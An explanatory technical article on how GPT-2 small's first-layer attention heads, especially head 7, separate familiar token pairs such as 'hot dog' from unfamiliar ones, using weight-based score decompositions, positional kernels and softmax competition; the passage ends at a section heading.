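# How small transformers represent familiar and unfamiliar token sequences

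## What does it mean for a model to find a token pair familiar?

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token pair, or bigram, is a prefix token followed by a suffix token. Some pairs, such as "hot dog", recur in training text as a unit, while others, such as "hot cat", hardly occur even though both words are common. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether a model's internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of pair and, if so, which parts of the model are responsible.

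Much of the detailed work is on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny and long outdated, but anyone can download its weights. Every quantity in its first layer depends directly on which tokens are in which positions, so a researcher can follow a token pair through the arithmetic almost by hand.

### Why names and words come apart

GPT-2's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Byte-pair encoding built this vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occurred together most often. Common words therefore became single tokens, and rarer ones stayed in fragments. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which GPT-2 receives as "Liber" and "tarian". Likewise, "sapiens" becomes " sap"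 and "iens", and neither split has much to do with what the words mean.

The space before a word counts as part of the token. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15,496 at the very start of a text and token 18,435 after a space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that a less common word such as " Ralph" may be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" when it opens a paragraph or a quotation. Words that differ only in capitalization, such as " hot" and " Hot", are also different tokens.

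A token pair can be two fragments of one word, such as " sap" and "iens", or two whole words that name something together, such as " hot" and " dog". Both kinds of pair enter the first layer as two adjacent vectors, and the layer does not treat them differently.

### "hot dog" and "hot cat" in the first layer

Suppose that a text has " hot" at position $i-1$ and " dog" at position $i$. One learned table supplies 768 numbers for each token, and another supplies 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions that a text can fill. The model adds the two:

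$$x_i = e_{\text{dog}} + p_i$$

This sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. So far the vector for " dog" carries no information about " hot", because it would be the same after any other word.

Before each further step a LayerNorm operation rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and then multiplies and shifts the result by learned constants:

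$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Kamoda and colleagues point out that everything here except the division is a fixed affine map, which analysts can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division is harder to handle because $\sigma$ depends on the token and its position together.

Information passes between positions only in the attention layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, each of width 64, and each head computes three vectors at every position. The query stands for what the current position should match, the key for what a position offers to be matched against, and the value for what that position passes on:

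$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_Q + b_Q \qquad k_j = \mathrm{LN}(x_j)W_K + b_K \qquad v_j = \mathrm{LN}(x_j)W_V + b_V$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the query-key score, the number by which a head rates how strongly position $i$ should attend to position $j$. GPT-2 is a causal model, so $j$ can only be the current position or an earlier one. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

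$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

Suppose the text is "a hot dog", and a head at " dog" gives " hot" a score of 24 and the other two tokens a score of 0. If the scores are divided by 8 before the softmax, " hot" gets about 91% of the attention. With a score of 8, it would get only 58%. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a moderate change in score can turn a spread-out attention pattern into one focused almost entirely on a single token.

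The head multiplies the weighted sum of values by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at " dog". Elhage and colleagues show that the 12 heads are independent and additive. In the usual description, the layer stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is mathematically the same as 12 separate additions. After this step, the stream at " dog" can contain information about " hot" for the first time.

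Next comes the MLP layer. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on building GPT-2, gives its size as 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron has a vector $w$ of 768 input weights and computes one number, its pre-activation, from the stream $r_i$ as the heads have left it:

$$z = \mathrm{LN}(r_i)\cdot w + b$$

A smooth function called GELU leaves large positive values of $z$ almost unchanged and maps large negative values to roughly zero. The result scales the neuron's output vector, which is then added to the stream. Eleven more layers follow. Numbering starts from zero, so head 0.7 and neuron 0.2946 are head 7 and neuron 2946 in the first layer.

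Since the stream is a sum, so is the pre-activation, once one treats LayerNorm's divisor as given. One part, the skip contribution, comes from the current token's own embedding without passing between positions. The rest, apart from position terms and constants, consists of one head contribution per head. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes the contribution of head $h$ as an average over the attended tokens, weighted by attention:

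$$c_h = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, t^h_j$$

Here $t^h_j$ is the token contribution, the amount token $j$ would add to the neuron's pre-activation through that head if it received all the attention. Gibson also separates the effect of content on a head's attention from the head's positional kernel, which is how the head would spread its attention over positions if token content made no difference.

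Replacing " dog" with " cat" changes the vector at position $i$ before any attention head acts. A neuron that is active on "hot dog" and inactive on "hot cat" may therefore be responding to " dog" alone, so the contrast is weak evidence that the neuron responds to the pair.

If every head divided its attention in the same way whatever the tokens were, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation would be one number for the prefix plus one for the suffix, leaving aside the LayerNorm divisor and holding the rest of the text constant. The pre-activations for "hot dog" and "real estate" would then have the same sum as those for "hot estate" and "real dog", because both sums contain the same four numbers. If both real expressions cleared a threshold, at least one of the scrambled pairs would clear it too. So a single first-layer neuron can respond to the fit between two tokens only if something upstream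 depends on their combination. The obvious candidate is the query-key score, in which the vectors of the two tokens are multiplied together.

### Recognition, prediction and repetition

Recognising that " hot" and " dog" belong together is different from predicting " dog" from " hot", though the two are easy to confuse. A model makes the prediction at the prefix token, " hot", before the suffix arrives. It can recognise the pair only at the suffix token, " dog", when both tokens are available.

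A model can predict the second token of a pair well without containing a recogniser for the pair. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which converts a token's embedding straight into next-token probabilities. It has no attention, so it cannot represent a pair, but it can still learn to approximate bigram statistics, which is the best it can do in training. In larger models the same direct path still helps with bigrams, for example by predicting that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Other researchers have searched full-sized models for the small subnetworks that make bigram predictions. A model can also recognise a pair without having strongly predicted its second token. So many surnames can follow " George" that " Bush" may get only a modest probability, but the pair is easy to recognise once " Bush" appears.

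Repetition of a pair within a text is different from its frequency in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study attention heads that complete patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A once before, these induction heads raise the probability of B after the next A. In a story about a hot cat, they would favour " cat" after the second " hot", however rare the pair was in training. Olsson and colleagues identify such heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where stored statistics about pairs do not help.

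Induction also needs two attention layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's position, and a head in a later layer attends to a position whose predecessor matches the current token. So induction cannot explain anything that GPT-2's first layer does with a pair. A first-layer head can attend to an earlier copy of the current token, but it has no access to the tokens next to that copy. Heads that attend mainly to the current token or its earlier copies are called duplicate-token heads.

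A model can carry information about the previous token without joining the two tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured the difference in Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from Meta. They took two inputs with the same last token, copied the output of one early attention layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the final representation moved toward that of the source input. The copy closed 50.8% of the gap for artificially split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Attention therefore carries some information about the previous token in both cases, but its effect is about eight times as large when the tokens are fragments of one word.

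### Three working definitions of "familiar"

Kamoda and colleagues treat a token pair as familiar if it is frequent. They count the bigrams in OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training text, and measure how well the weights of each head pick out the frequent ones. This measure covers the whole vocabulary and requires no subjective judgment, but it doesn't account for meaning.

*localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed account of familiar pairs in GPT-2's first layer. It treats fixed expressions and names as familiar. Its familiar pairs are " George Bush", " hot dog", " Social Security", " real estate" and " Air Force", and its unfamiliar pairs are " Shark car", " Hot cat", " Arctic vine", " Time swing" and " Bottle Loop". These lists are based on a sense of what is an expression, not on frequency counts. All the unfamiliar pairs begin with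 a capital letter, but only three of the familiar ones do. Even " hot dog" and " Hot cat" therefore have different first tokens.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a more demanding test, based on whether the model can recall facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues prompted two of Google's Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or miss the tested attributes but be able to recall other facts about the entity. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries of interpretable directions, to find directions inside the model that respond to known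 or to unknown entities.

These definitions disagree even on simple pairs. The pair "the dog" is familiar by frequency, almost certainly more so than "hot dog", but it is not a fixed expression and does not name an entity about which a model could recall anything. The pair "hot dog" is both frequent and a fixed expression, but it falls outside the four categories of the recall test. "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player in the examples of Ferrando and colleagues, also fails the recall test. Yet its two ordinary tokens together look exactly like a name, so a reader compiling a list of names might well include it. It might also pass a corpus count, since real people have such names.

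The definitions share the idea that a familiar pair appeared often enough in training for the model to treat it as a unit. None of them measures that directly, and a result under one definition does not carry over to another without further evidence. For example, a frequency measure gives a head credit for attending from " dog" to " the", even though that head may have nothing to do with expressions.

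### The detokenization hypothesis

Treating a pair as a unit corresponds to what researchers call detokenization, the joining of several tokens into one representation of the word or name they spell. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to 2022 work by Elhage's group on softmax linear units, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. In models with these units, the group found early neurons that responded to words split into several tokens, such as "Libertarian", and suggested that the initial layers map these tokens to a representation of the whole word. In 2023, other researchers reported that ordinary models have neurons that respond to compound words, and early layers that build a single representation of a name such as "Beats Music".

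*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) made the idea the first stage of a general scheme. It proposes that language models work in four overlapping stages: detokenization, the building of features, the forming of predictions and a final sharpening. It describes the first stage as one in which models "integrate local context to transform raw token representations into coherent entities".

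Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers did little harm, but removing the first layer severely damaged the model, leaving its predictions diffuse and uncertain. They also measured how much attention goes to the five preceding tokens. This share was highest in early layers, as one would expect if those layers combine neighbouring tokens.

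This evidence is suggestive but fairly indirect. The deletion result shows that later layers need the first one, but not why, and Lad and colleagues themselves describe the first layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. Attention to nearby tokens would be as useful for grammar as for joining words. Whether a first-layer neuron can respond to a pair also depends on the architecture. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so first-layer neurons receive only the current token. In GPT-2, the MLP comes after attention, so they can in principle respond to a pair.

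Busigin and Pinter have since found a more direct way to test whether joining succeeds. They artificially split words that exist as single tokens, then compare the late-layer representations of the split and intact versions. The results can vary widely. When "advanced" is split into " ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B makes nearly the same next-token predictions as it does for the whole word. When the split is " advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word. This comparison isn't possible for "hot dog", because the vocabulary has no single token for it.

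Detokenization also requires more than recognition does. To join " hot" and " dog", a model has to build a vector particular to that food and distinct from the one for "real estate", whereas recognising the pair takes only a single number that is high for every familiar pair and low for the rest. A model could do all the joining that the hypothesis describes without ever computing such a number. Researchers checking whether GPT-2 small computes one have to start with the attention heads, since nothing else in the first layer moves information between the two tokens.

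## Which attention heads can tell familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones?

Most of the 12 attention heads in GPT-2 small's first layer are unlikely to help tell familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones. To help recognize "hot dog", a head at " dog" must give " hot" a higher query-key score than most other tokens that might have come before, and it must attend to the position just before " dog" rather than one far back in the text. A researcher can check both conditions in the weights, without running the model on any text.

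More commonly, researchers choose some prompts, run the model and inspect the attention patterns. The findings then depend on the prompts, which cover only a tiny fraction of the 2.5 billion possible token pairs (50,257 squared). In the first layer, the score between any two tokens at any two positions can be calculated without running prompts, because every input vector is one row of the token table plus one row of the position table. Earlier researchers calculated scores for token pairs this way but left out LayerNorm, which Kamoda and colleagues included.

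### Six terms in one score

The derivation starts by folding the fixed part of LayerNorm, including its learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$, into the query weights and bias:

$$W_Q' = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_Q \qquad b_Q' = \beta W_Q + b_Q$$

Here $d$ is 768, and the matrix in brackets subtracts the mean. The same change applies to the keys and values. LayerNorm then only divides each vector by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model's output stays exactly the same.

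We can drop the key bias too. When position $i$ attends to position $j$, the key bias adds $q_i \cdot b_K'$ to the score, which doesn't depend on $j$, so every position that $i$ can attend to gets the same addition. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this doesn't change the attention. *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)*, a web note with the same derivation, shows that adding $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. If the three tokens of "a hot dog" have scores of 0, 24 and 0, adding 8 to each still leaves " hot" with 91% of the attention.

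The query bias doesn't cancel, because it multiplies the vector of the attended token. With $W_{QK} = W_Q' W_K'^\top$ and $b_{QK} = b_Q' W_K'^\top$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The last step is to replace each $x$ with its token embedding $e$ plus its position embedding $p$ and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top + p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top + e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b_{QK} e_j^\top + b_{QK} p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

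| Term | Numerator | What the numerator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | $e_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$ | current token and attended token |
| Position-position | $p_i W_{QK} p_j^\top$ | current position and attended position |
| Position-token | $p_i W_{QK} e_j^\top$ | current position and attended token |
| Token-position | $e_i W_{QK} p_j^\top$ | current token and attended position |
| Token self-assertion | $b_{QK} e_j^\top$ | attended token only |
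| Position self-assertion | $b_{QK} p_j^\top$ | attended position only |

Kamoda and colleagues call the two bias terms "self-assertion" because these terms raise or lower an attended token's score regardless of the current token. Only the token-token term combines the embeddings of both tokens, so a match between " hot" and " dog" can affect the score only through that term.

To measure how much each term matters, Kamoda and colleagues subtracted one term at a time, recomputed the attention weights and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and original weights. In heads 1 and 7, the token-token term, the position-position term and the two self-assertion terms all made a sizeable difference, while the two mixed terms made less. For this search, one can therefore study a head's response to tokens and its response to positions separately without losing much.

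There is also causal evidence, from deeper in the model, that a self-assertion term can be important. In GPT-2, as in many transformers, much of the attention goes to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this partly to the query bias. In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first position 56% of their attention on average, over all layers except the first three and the last. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 25%.

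### Matching suffixes to their prefixes

Kamoda and colleagues took words and names that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two tokens, fixed the suffix, and computed the token-token term for all 50,257 possible prefixes. For the suffix "iens", the highest-scoring prefix in heads 4 and 7 is " sap", which makes " sapiens". The second-highest in head 7 is "Al", which makes "Aliens". For "tarian", the highest-scoring prefix in head 4 is "Liber".

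The published version has a longer list, which includes many pairs of whole words. In head 7, the top prefix for " Einstein" is " Albert", and the top prefixes for " Korea" are " North" and " South", with and without the leading space. The high-scoring prefixes for " Jackson" include Michael, Peter, Jesse and Janet, and those for " chloride" include aluminum, copper, vinyl, sodium and platinum. The same head therefore matches both fragments of one word and separate words that together name something.

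Selected examples are weak evidence, since a ranking of 50,257 tokens may well have something sensible near the top by chance. Kamoda and colleagues therefore scored every head on the whole vocabulary, using bigram counts from OpenWebText. For a given suffix, they moved a threshold down the ranking of prefixes and recorded the share of corpus occurrences above it. The area under the resulting curve (AUROC) is 1 if the prefixes that occur with the suffix all come first and about 0.5 if the order is random. For "iens", it is 0.90 in head 7 and 0.57 in head 1.

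Head 7 has the highest AUROC averaged over all suffix tokens, at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. The lowest averages are 0.40 for heads 1 and 9 and 0.29 for head 5. A value below 0.5 means that the prefixes that really occur tend to score lower than other tokens.

This test is broad, but a head can score high on it without matching prefixes to suffixes. Very common prefixes such as " the" and " of" dominate the counts for many suffixes, so a head would do well if its token-token term were high for " the" whatever the suffix. Gibson reports that heads 0, 6 and 8 emphasise stop words (the most common function words) to varying degrees, which might explain part of the 0.79 for head 6 and the 0.73 for head 0. It can't fully explain the scores, because head 8 gets only 0.44.

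Subtracting each prefix's average score over all suffixes and then repeating the test would be a useful control, but Kamoda and colleagues don't report one. There are two reasons to think head 7's matching is real. Its top prefixes include specific names such as " Albert", which are far from the most common tokens. Its token self-assertion term, which the AUROC leaves out, also works against common tokens.

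The average also gives every suffix the same weight, so a rare fragment counts as much as " dog". A head that was excellent for one class of suffixes and useless for the rest would get a middling score. Heads 3 and 4 may be examples. Their averages are only 0.63 and 0.69, but head 3 ranks "Tok" first for "yo", and head 4 gets " sapiens", "Libertarian" and "North Korea" right.

No head could store an exact list of pairs. $W_{QK}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of two matrices that pass through the head's 64-dimensional query and key space. In the token-token term, each token is represented by 64 numbers when it is the suffix and another 64 when it is the prefix. Apart from the LayerNorm divisors, these numbers determine all 2.5 billion scores, so some unrelated pairs will inevitably score high. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection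 features*, a post on the same first layer, reports that selecting pairs by head 7's score alone leaves many nonsense ones, and suggests the rank of 64 as the most likely cause. A high score in head 7 is therefore only partial evidence that a pair is familiar.

### How far back a head attends

A good token-token score is of little use if the head attends mostly to distant tokens. Kamoda and colleagues looked at the two terms that involve only positions. The position self-assertion term rises almost linearly with $j$, which favours recent tokens because the highest available values of $j$ are always the nearest. The position-position term adds a wave that also tends to be high near the current position. After the softmax exponentiates the sum, the wave almost disappears and attention falls on nearby tokens.

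Kamoda and colleagues then compared this position-only prediction with real attention at position 500 in OpenWebText texts. The two were similar for head 7, but head 1 differed from the prediction and attended mostly to position 500 itself, because its token-token term far outweighs its position terms.

Gibson separates content from position more explicitly, approximating each key as a sum of two parts, $k_j \approx E_j + P_j$. LayerNorm's divisor makes an exact separation impossible. The content part $E_j$ is the key the attended token would have at the current position. The position part $P_j$ is how much the key changes because of the token's actual position, for a token of typical length.

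The approximation works because GPT-2's token embeddings are nearly orthogonal to its position embeddings, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and the length of the position embeddings changes slowly with position. The divisor for a given token therefore hardly changes between neighbouring positions. It varies more between tokens, by about 20% either way, which makes the position part less accurate. Gibson limits this error by measuring positions relative to the current one, so that $P_j$ is small for nearby tokens, where most heads in this layer put most of their attention.

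The softmax exponentiates scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Attention therefore splits into two factors:

$$\alpha_{ij} \approx \frac{\mathrm{pos}_{ij}\,\mathrm{content}_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i}\mathrm{pos}_{im}\,\mathrm{content}_{im}}$$

$$\mathrm{pos}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot P_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right) \qquad \mathrm{content}_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot E_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

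The first factor, $\mathrm{pos}_{ij}$, is the positional kernel. The content factor raises or lowers each position's share of attention according to the token there. The kernel combines the three terms of the six-part formula that contain $p_j$, and the content factor combines the three that contain $e_j$.

Gibson checked the approximation on 100 random texts from OpenWebText. The total variation distance between the true and approximate attention patterns was typically about 0.05, meaning that the approximation puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions. This result covers heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which all have broad kernels. Gibson reports no distance for heads with narrow kernels. Their position terms are steeper, so the inaccuracy in the position part could matter more for them.

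The kernels in the first layer come in three types. Local kernels concentrate on the last few positions, slowly decaying kernels spread attention over a long stretch of text but somewhat favor the recent part, and uniform kernels give roughly equal weight to the whole text. Gibson plots them at position 500 with " the" as the current token, but their shape changes little with either, so it makes sense to call a head local without specifying the token it attends from.

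### Combining the two tests

| Head | Average AUROC | Positional kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local |
| 11 | 0.81 | close to uniform |
| 6 | 0.79 | slowly decaying |
| 0 | 0.73 | slowly decaying |
| 4 | 0.69 | local |
| 3 | 0.63 | local |
| 10 | 0.62 | slowly decaying |
| 2 | 0.55 | slowly decaying |
| 8 | 0.44 | slowly decaying |
| 1 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| 9 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
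| 5 | 0.29 | close to uniform |

Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels. Kamoda and colleagues' plots are consistent with this grouping, since the position self-assertion term covers a much wider range in these heads than in the other nine. Of the three, only head 7 is also near the top for content. Heads 11 and 6 come close to head 7 on content but have broad kernels.

The broader a head's kernel, the higher the prefix must score on content to get most of the attention. Suppose the kernel gives the prefix's position 20% of the attention and the head needs to raise this to 90%. The prefix's content factor then has to be 36 times that of the surrounding tokens, which takes a lead of about 29 points in the score (before the division by 8). If the kernel gives the position only 1%, the factor has to be 891 and the lead about 54 points. Head 7's token-token scores run from about −35 to 31, so a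 lead of 29 points is well within the range, but a lead of 54 would take up most of it. A broad kernel also lets a head attend to distant matches. In a long article that mentions Michael at the start and Janet Jackson at the end, a head with a uniform kernel could give as much attention to " Michael" as to the " Janet" right before " Jackson".

The opposite failure is just as possible. A local head that always attends to the previous token, whether or not the two tokens belong together, would have the same attention pattern for "hot dog" and "hot cat". Its output would carry information about the prefix, but not about whether the prefix fits the suffix. The contributions from prefix and suffix would then simply add up again for a single neuron reading the stream, which is the same problem as before.

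The case against the broad heads is weaker for very short inputs. A uniform kernel gives each position 0.2% of the attention at position 500 but 20% at the fifth token, which is about what the local head in the example gave the prefix. So head 11 or head 6 might contribute when a researcher tests a pair in a short prompt, even if it does little for the same pair in the middle of a long article.

### Why heads 1 and 5 are set aside

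*Localising recognition* rules out heads 1 and 5 as carriers of information about the prefix because they are duplicate-token heads. If every position such a head attends to holds " dog", the value vectors all come from the same embedding and differ only in position. The head would then add the same thing to the residual stream at " dog" whether it follows " hot" or " real". The post therefore groups these two heads with the skip contribution.

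In Kamoda and colleagues' heatmaps of the token-token term, head 1 has a bright diagonal line where the current token and the attended token are the same. Its scores go up to 127, about four times the highest in head 7. A head can always attend to the current token, so head 1 has a strong match available even when the text contains no earlier copy of that token.

The low AUROC values of these heads fit this picture, but ranking the identical token first does not fully explain them. Moving one token to the top of a list of 50,257 would hardly change the AUROC. To get down to 0.40 or 0.29, the heads must also rank the real prefixes low in general. This would happen if tokens similar to the suffix also scored high, because a word seldom comes right after a near-copy of itself.

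The separation isn't perfect. For " Obama", " Barack" has the third-highest token-token score in head 1 and the fifth-highest in head 5, so these heads could carry a little information about the prefix. The amount depends on the gap between the scores. If " Obama" scored 40 points more than " Barack", and position made no difference, " Barack" would get less than 1% of the attention that " Obama" got. Counting heads 1 and 5 as part of the skip contribution is therefore a reasonable approximation.

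*Localising recognition* also ignores the remaining heads because their output depends mainly on distant tokens. That leaves heads 3, 4 and 7, of which head 7 is the strongest candidate.

### Where the weight-based method stops working

The method depends on several features of GPT-2 that newer models lack, including the learned table of absolute positions, which lets the input be split into $e$ and $p$. Most current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the input and rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Gibson points out that the relative attention a RoPE head gives two tokens can therefore change with their positions, even for a fixed query. In principle, a head could act as a duplicate-token head at even positions and an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models didn't rule out this kind of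 behavior. Some other schemes are easier to handle than GPT-2's. ALiBi, for example, adds a distance penalty directly to the score, so the kernel needs no approximation.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, offers a partial substitute for RoPE models. The score splits into a static part with matrix $G(0)$, which ignores position, and a part with matrix $P(\Delta)$, which changes with the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens. Bento compares their sizes, averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of distances (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length):

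$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, heads with low $\rho$ tended to be the ones that behave as induction heads (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74), which makes sense because induction heads match content at any distance. However, $\rho$ identifies pair-matching heads much less precisely than the GPT-2 analysis does. A head with high $\rho$ has scores that can vary a lot with distance, but it may not attend to the previous token. Also, $P(\Delta)$ still multiplies the vectors of both tokens, so content and position remain mixed.

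*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) distinguishes positional from symbolic attention by permuting the tokens and checking whether the attention stays at the same positions or moves with the tokens. RoPE rotates different parts of each vector at different frequencies. In these tests, the high frequencies were generally associated with positional attention and the lower ones with symbolic attention.

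Many newer models also lack the self-assertion terms, which exist only because GPT-2's queries have a bias. Kamoda and colleagues note that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such biases. These models must produce any similar effects another way. Ran-Milo and colleagues make the same point about attention to the first token, which is also common in models without query biases.

The analysis is also limited to the first layer, because from the second layer on, the input at each position mixes several tokens and no table lists all the possible inputs. The process may well only begin in the first layer. Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned absolute positions, like GPT-2, take 5 to 10 layers to join split words, while RoPE models take 1 to 5. Even if a head in GPT-2's first layer looks mediocre at telling familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones, similar heads in later layers might do most of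 that task.

A word that is already a single token doesn't need joining to the token before it, so the first layer's bias towards nearby tokens should switch off there. Kamoda and colleagues couldn't say where in the weights this happens. A head can't stop attending, because its attention weights have to add up to one, but it could send the attention somewhere harmless, such as the first token of the text. The position embedding there has an exceptionally large variance, and dividing by it moves a negative score closer to zero, which gives the first token an advantage. But Kamoda and colleagues found that in long contexts nearby tokens score higher despite this advantage, so it can't fully explain the switch in head 7.

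The other possibility is that a head spreads its attention over several nearby tokens so that none contributes much. *localising recognition* reports something like this in head 7, which concentrates its attention on the prefix in familiar pairs and spreads it over about five tokens in unfamiliar ones.

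## How does attention differ on familiar and unfamiliar pairs?

The LessWrong post with the five familiar and five unfamiliar pairs plots head 7's attention at the second token. Almost all of the attention goes to the previous token in familiar pairs, while in unfamiliar pairs it is spread over about five tokens. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features* describes the same contrast, but it is an earlier version of the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

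The evidence for this contrast is thin. The later post plots how much each head contributes to a neuron for only 20 inputs, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar, and doesn't explain how it got 20 inputs from ten pairs. Both posts describe the attention patterns in words and give no averages over a larger set of pairs. The contrast is still plausible because it follows from how the softmax works.

### Competition for attention

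Since attention weights add up to one, raising one token's score lowers every other token's share. The size of the effect follows from Gibson's formula, which multiplies each token's kernel value by its content factor.

Here is an invented example. In a text of six tokens, a head's kernel gives 0.3 to the previous token, 0.3 to the current token and 0.1 to each of the four tokens before those. If all content factors equal 1, the attention is the same as the kernel. Now suppose that the prefix matches the suffix well enough to have a content factor of $e^4$, or about 55, while the other factors stay at 1:

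$$\alpha_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{0.3\,e^4}{0.3\,e^4 + 0.3 + 0.4} \approx 0.96$$

The current token's share drops from 0.30 to 0.02, and the other four tokens' combined share drops from 0.40 to 0.02, although their own scores haven't changed.

More generally, if the kernel gives the prefix a share $p$, and the prefix's score is $\delta$ points higher than that of every other token (after the division by 8), then

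$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

The table shows the effect of different leads in the invented example. Its last column uses the entropy of the attention pattern, $H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Attention shared equally among $e^H$ tokens would have the same entropy.

| Lead $\delta$ | Content factor | Share on prefix | Effective number of tokens |
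|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

The first row resembles head 7's pattern on unfamiliar pairs, and the last row resembles its pattern on familiar ones. Attention stays close to the kernel when no token has a large lead, so the head doesn't need to detect that a pair is unfamiliar.

A lead of 4 is realistic for head 7. *Enumerating objects a model “knows”* reports that most known pairs score about 4.0 above the average for their suffix. The post doesn't specify whether this is measured before or after the division by 8, but only a lead of 4.0 after the division fits the attention patterns. If it were measured before, the division would shrink the lead to 0.5, and the prefix in the example would get only 41% of the attention.

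The post also requires the prefix to score higher than the current token. If " dog" matched itself as well as it matched " hot", each would get 49% in the example. About 1 million of the 2.5 billion possible pairs meet both conditions, or roughly 20 prefixes per suffix.

### Why a list of token pairs is not enough

Because of this competition, a list of what a head does for each pair of tokens can't fully describe the head. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer without MLPs as a set of skip-trigrams, which are rules by which one earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the probability of a particular next token.

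A small prediction task shows what such a list leaves out. The model receives three letters and predicts the fourth, and the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Knowing just one of the first two letters doesn't help, since T and F remain equally likely. Adding separate evidence from the two letters doesn't help either, because this is the exclusive-or problem, which no weighted sum of the two can solve.

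Two attention heads can solve the task. At Q, the first head attends almost entirely to B if B is present, and then adds nothing to the prediction. In this head, B affects the prediction only by taking attention away from C and D. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D, and favours T after C and F after D. The second head works the same way with A in place of B, but favours F after C and T after D.

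How much attention " dog" gives to " hot" depends on both the score between them and the scores of every other token " dog" can attend to. One could keep the skip-trigram description by adding that the rules compete for attention, but then each rule's effect would depend on the rest of the text.

### How to measure the difference

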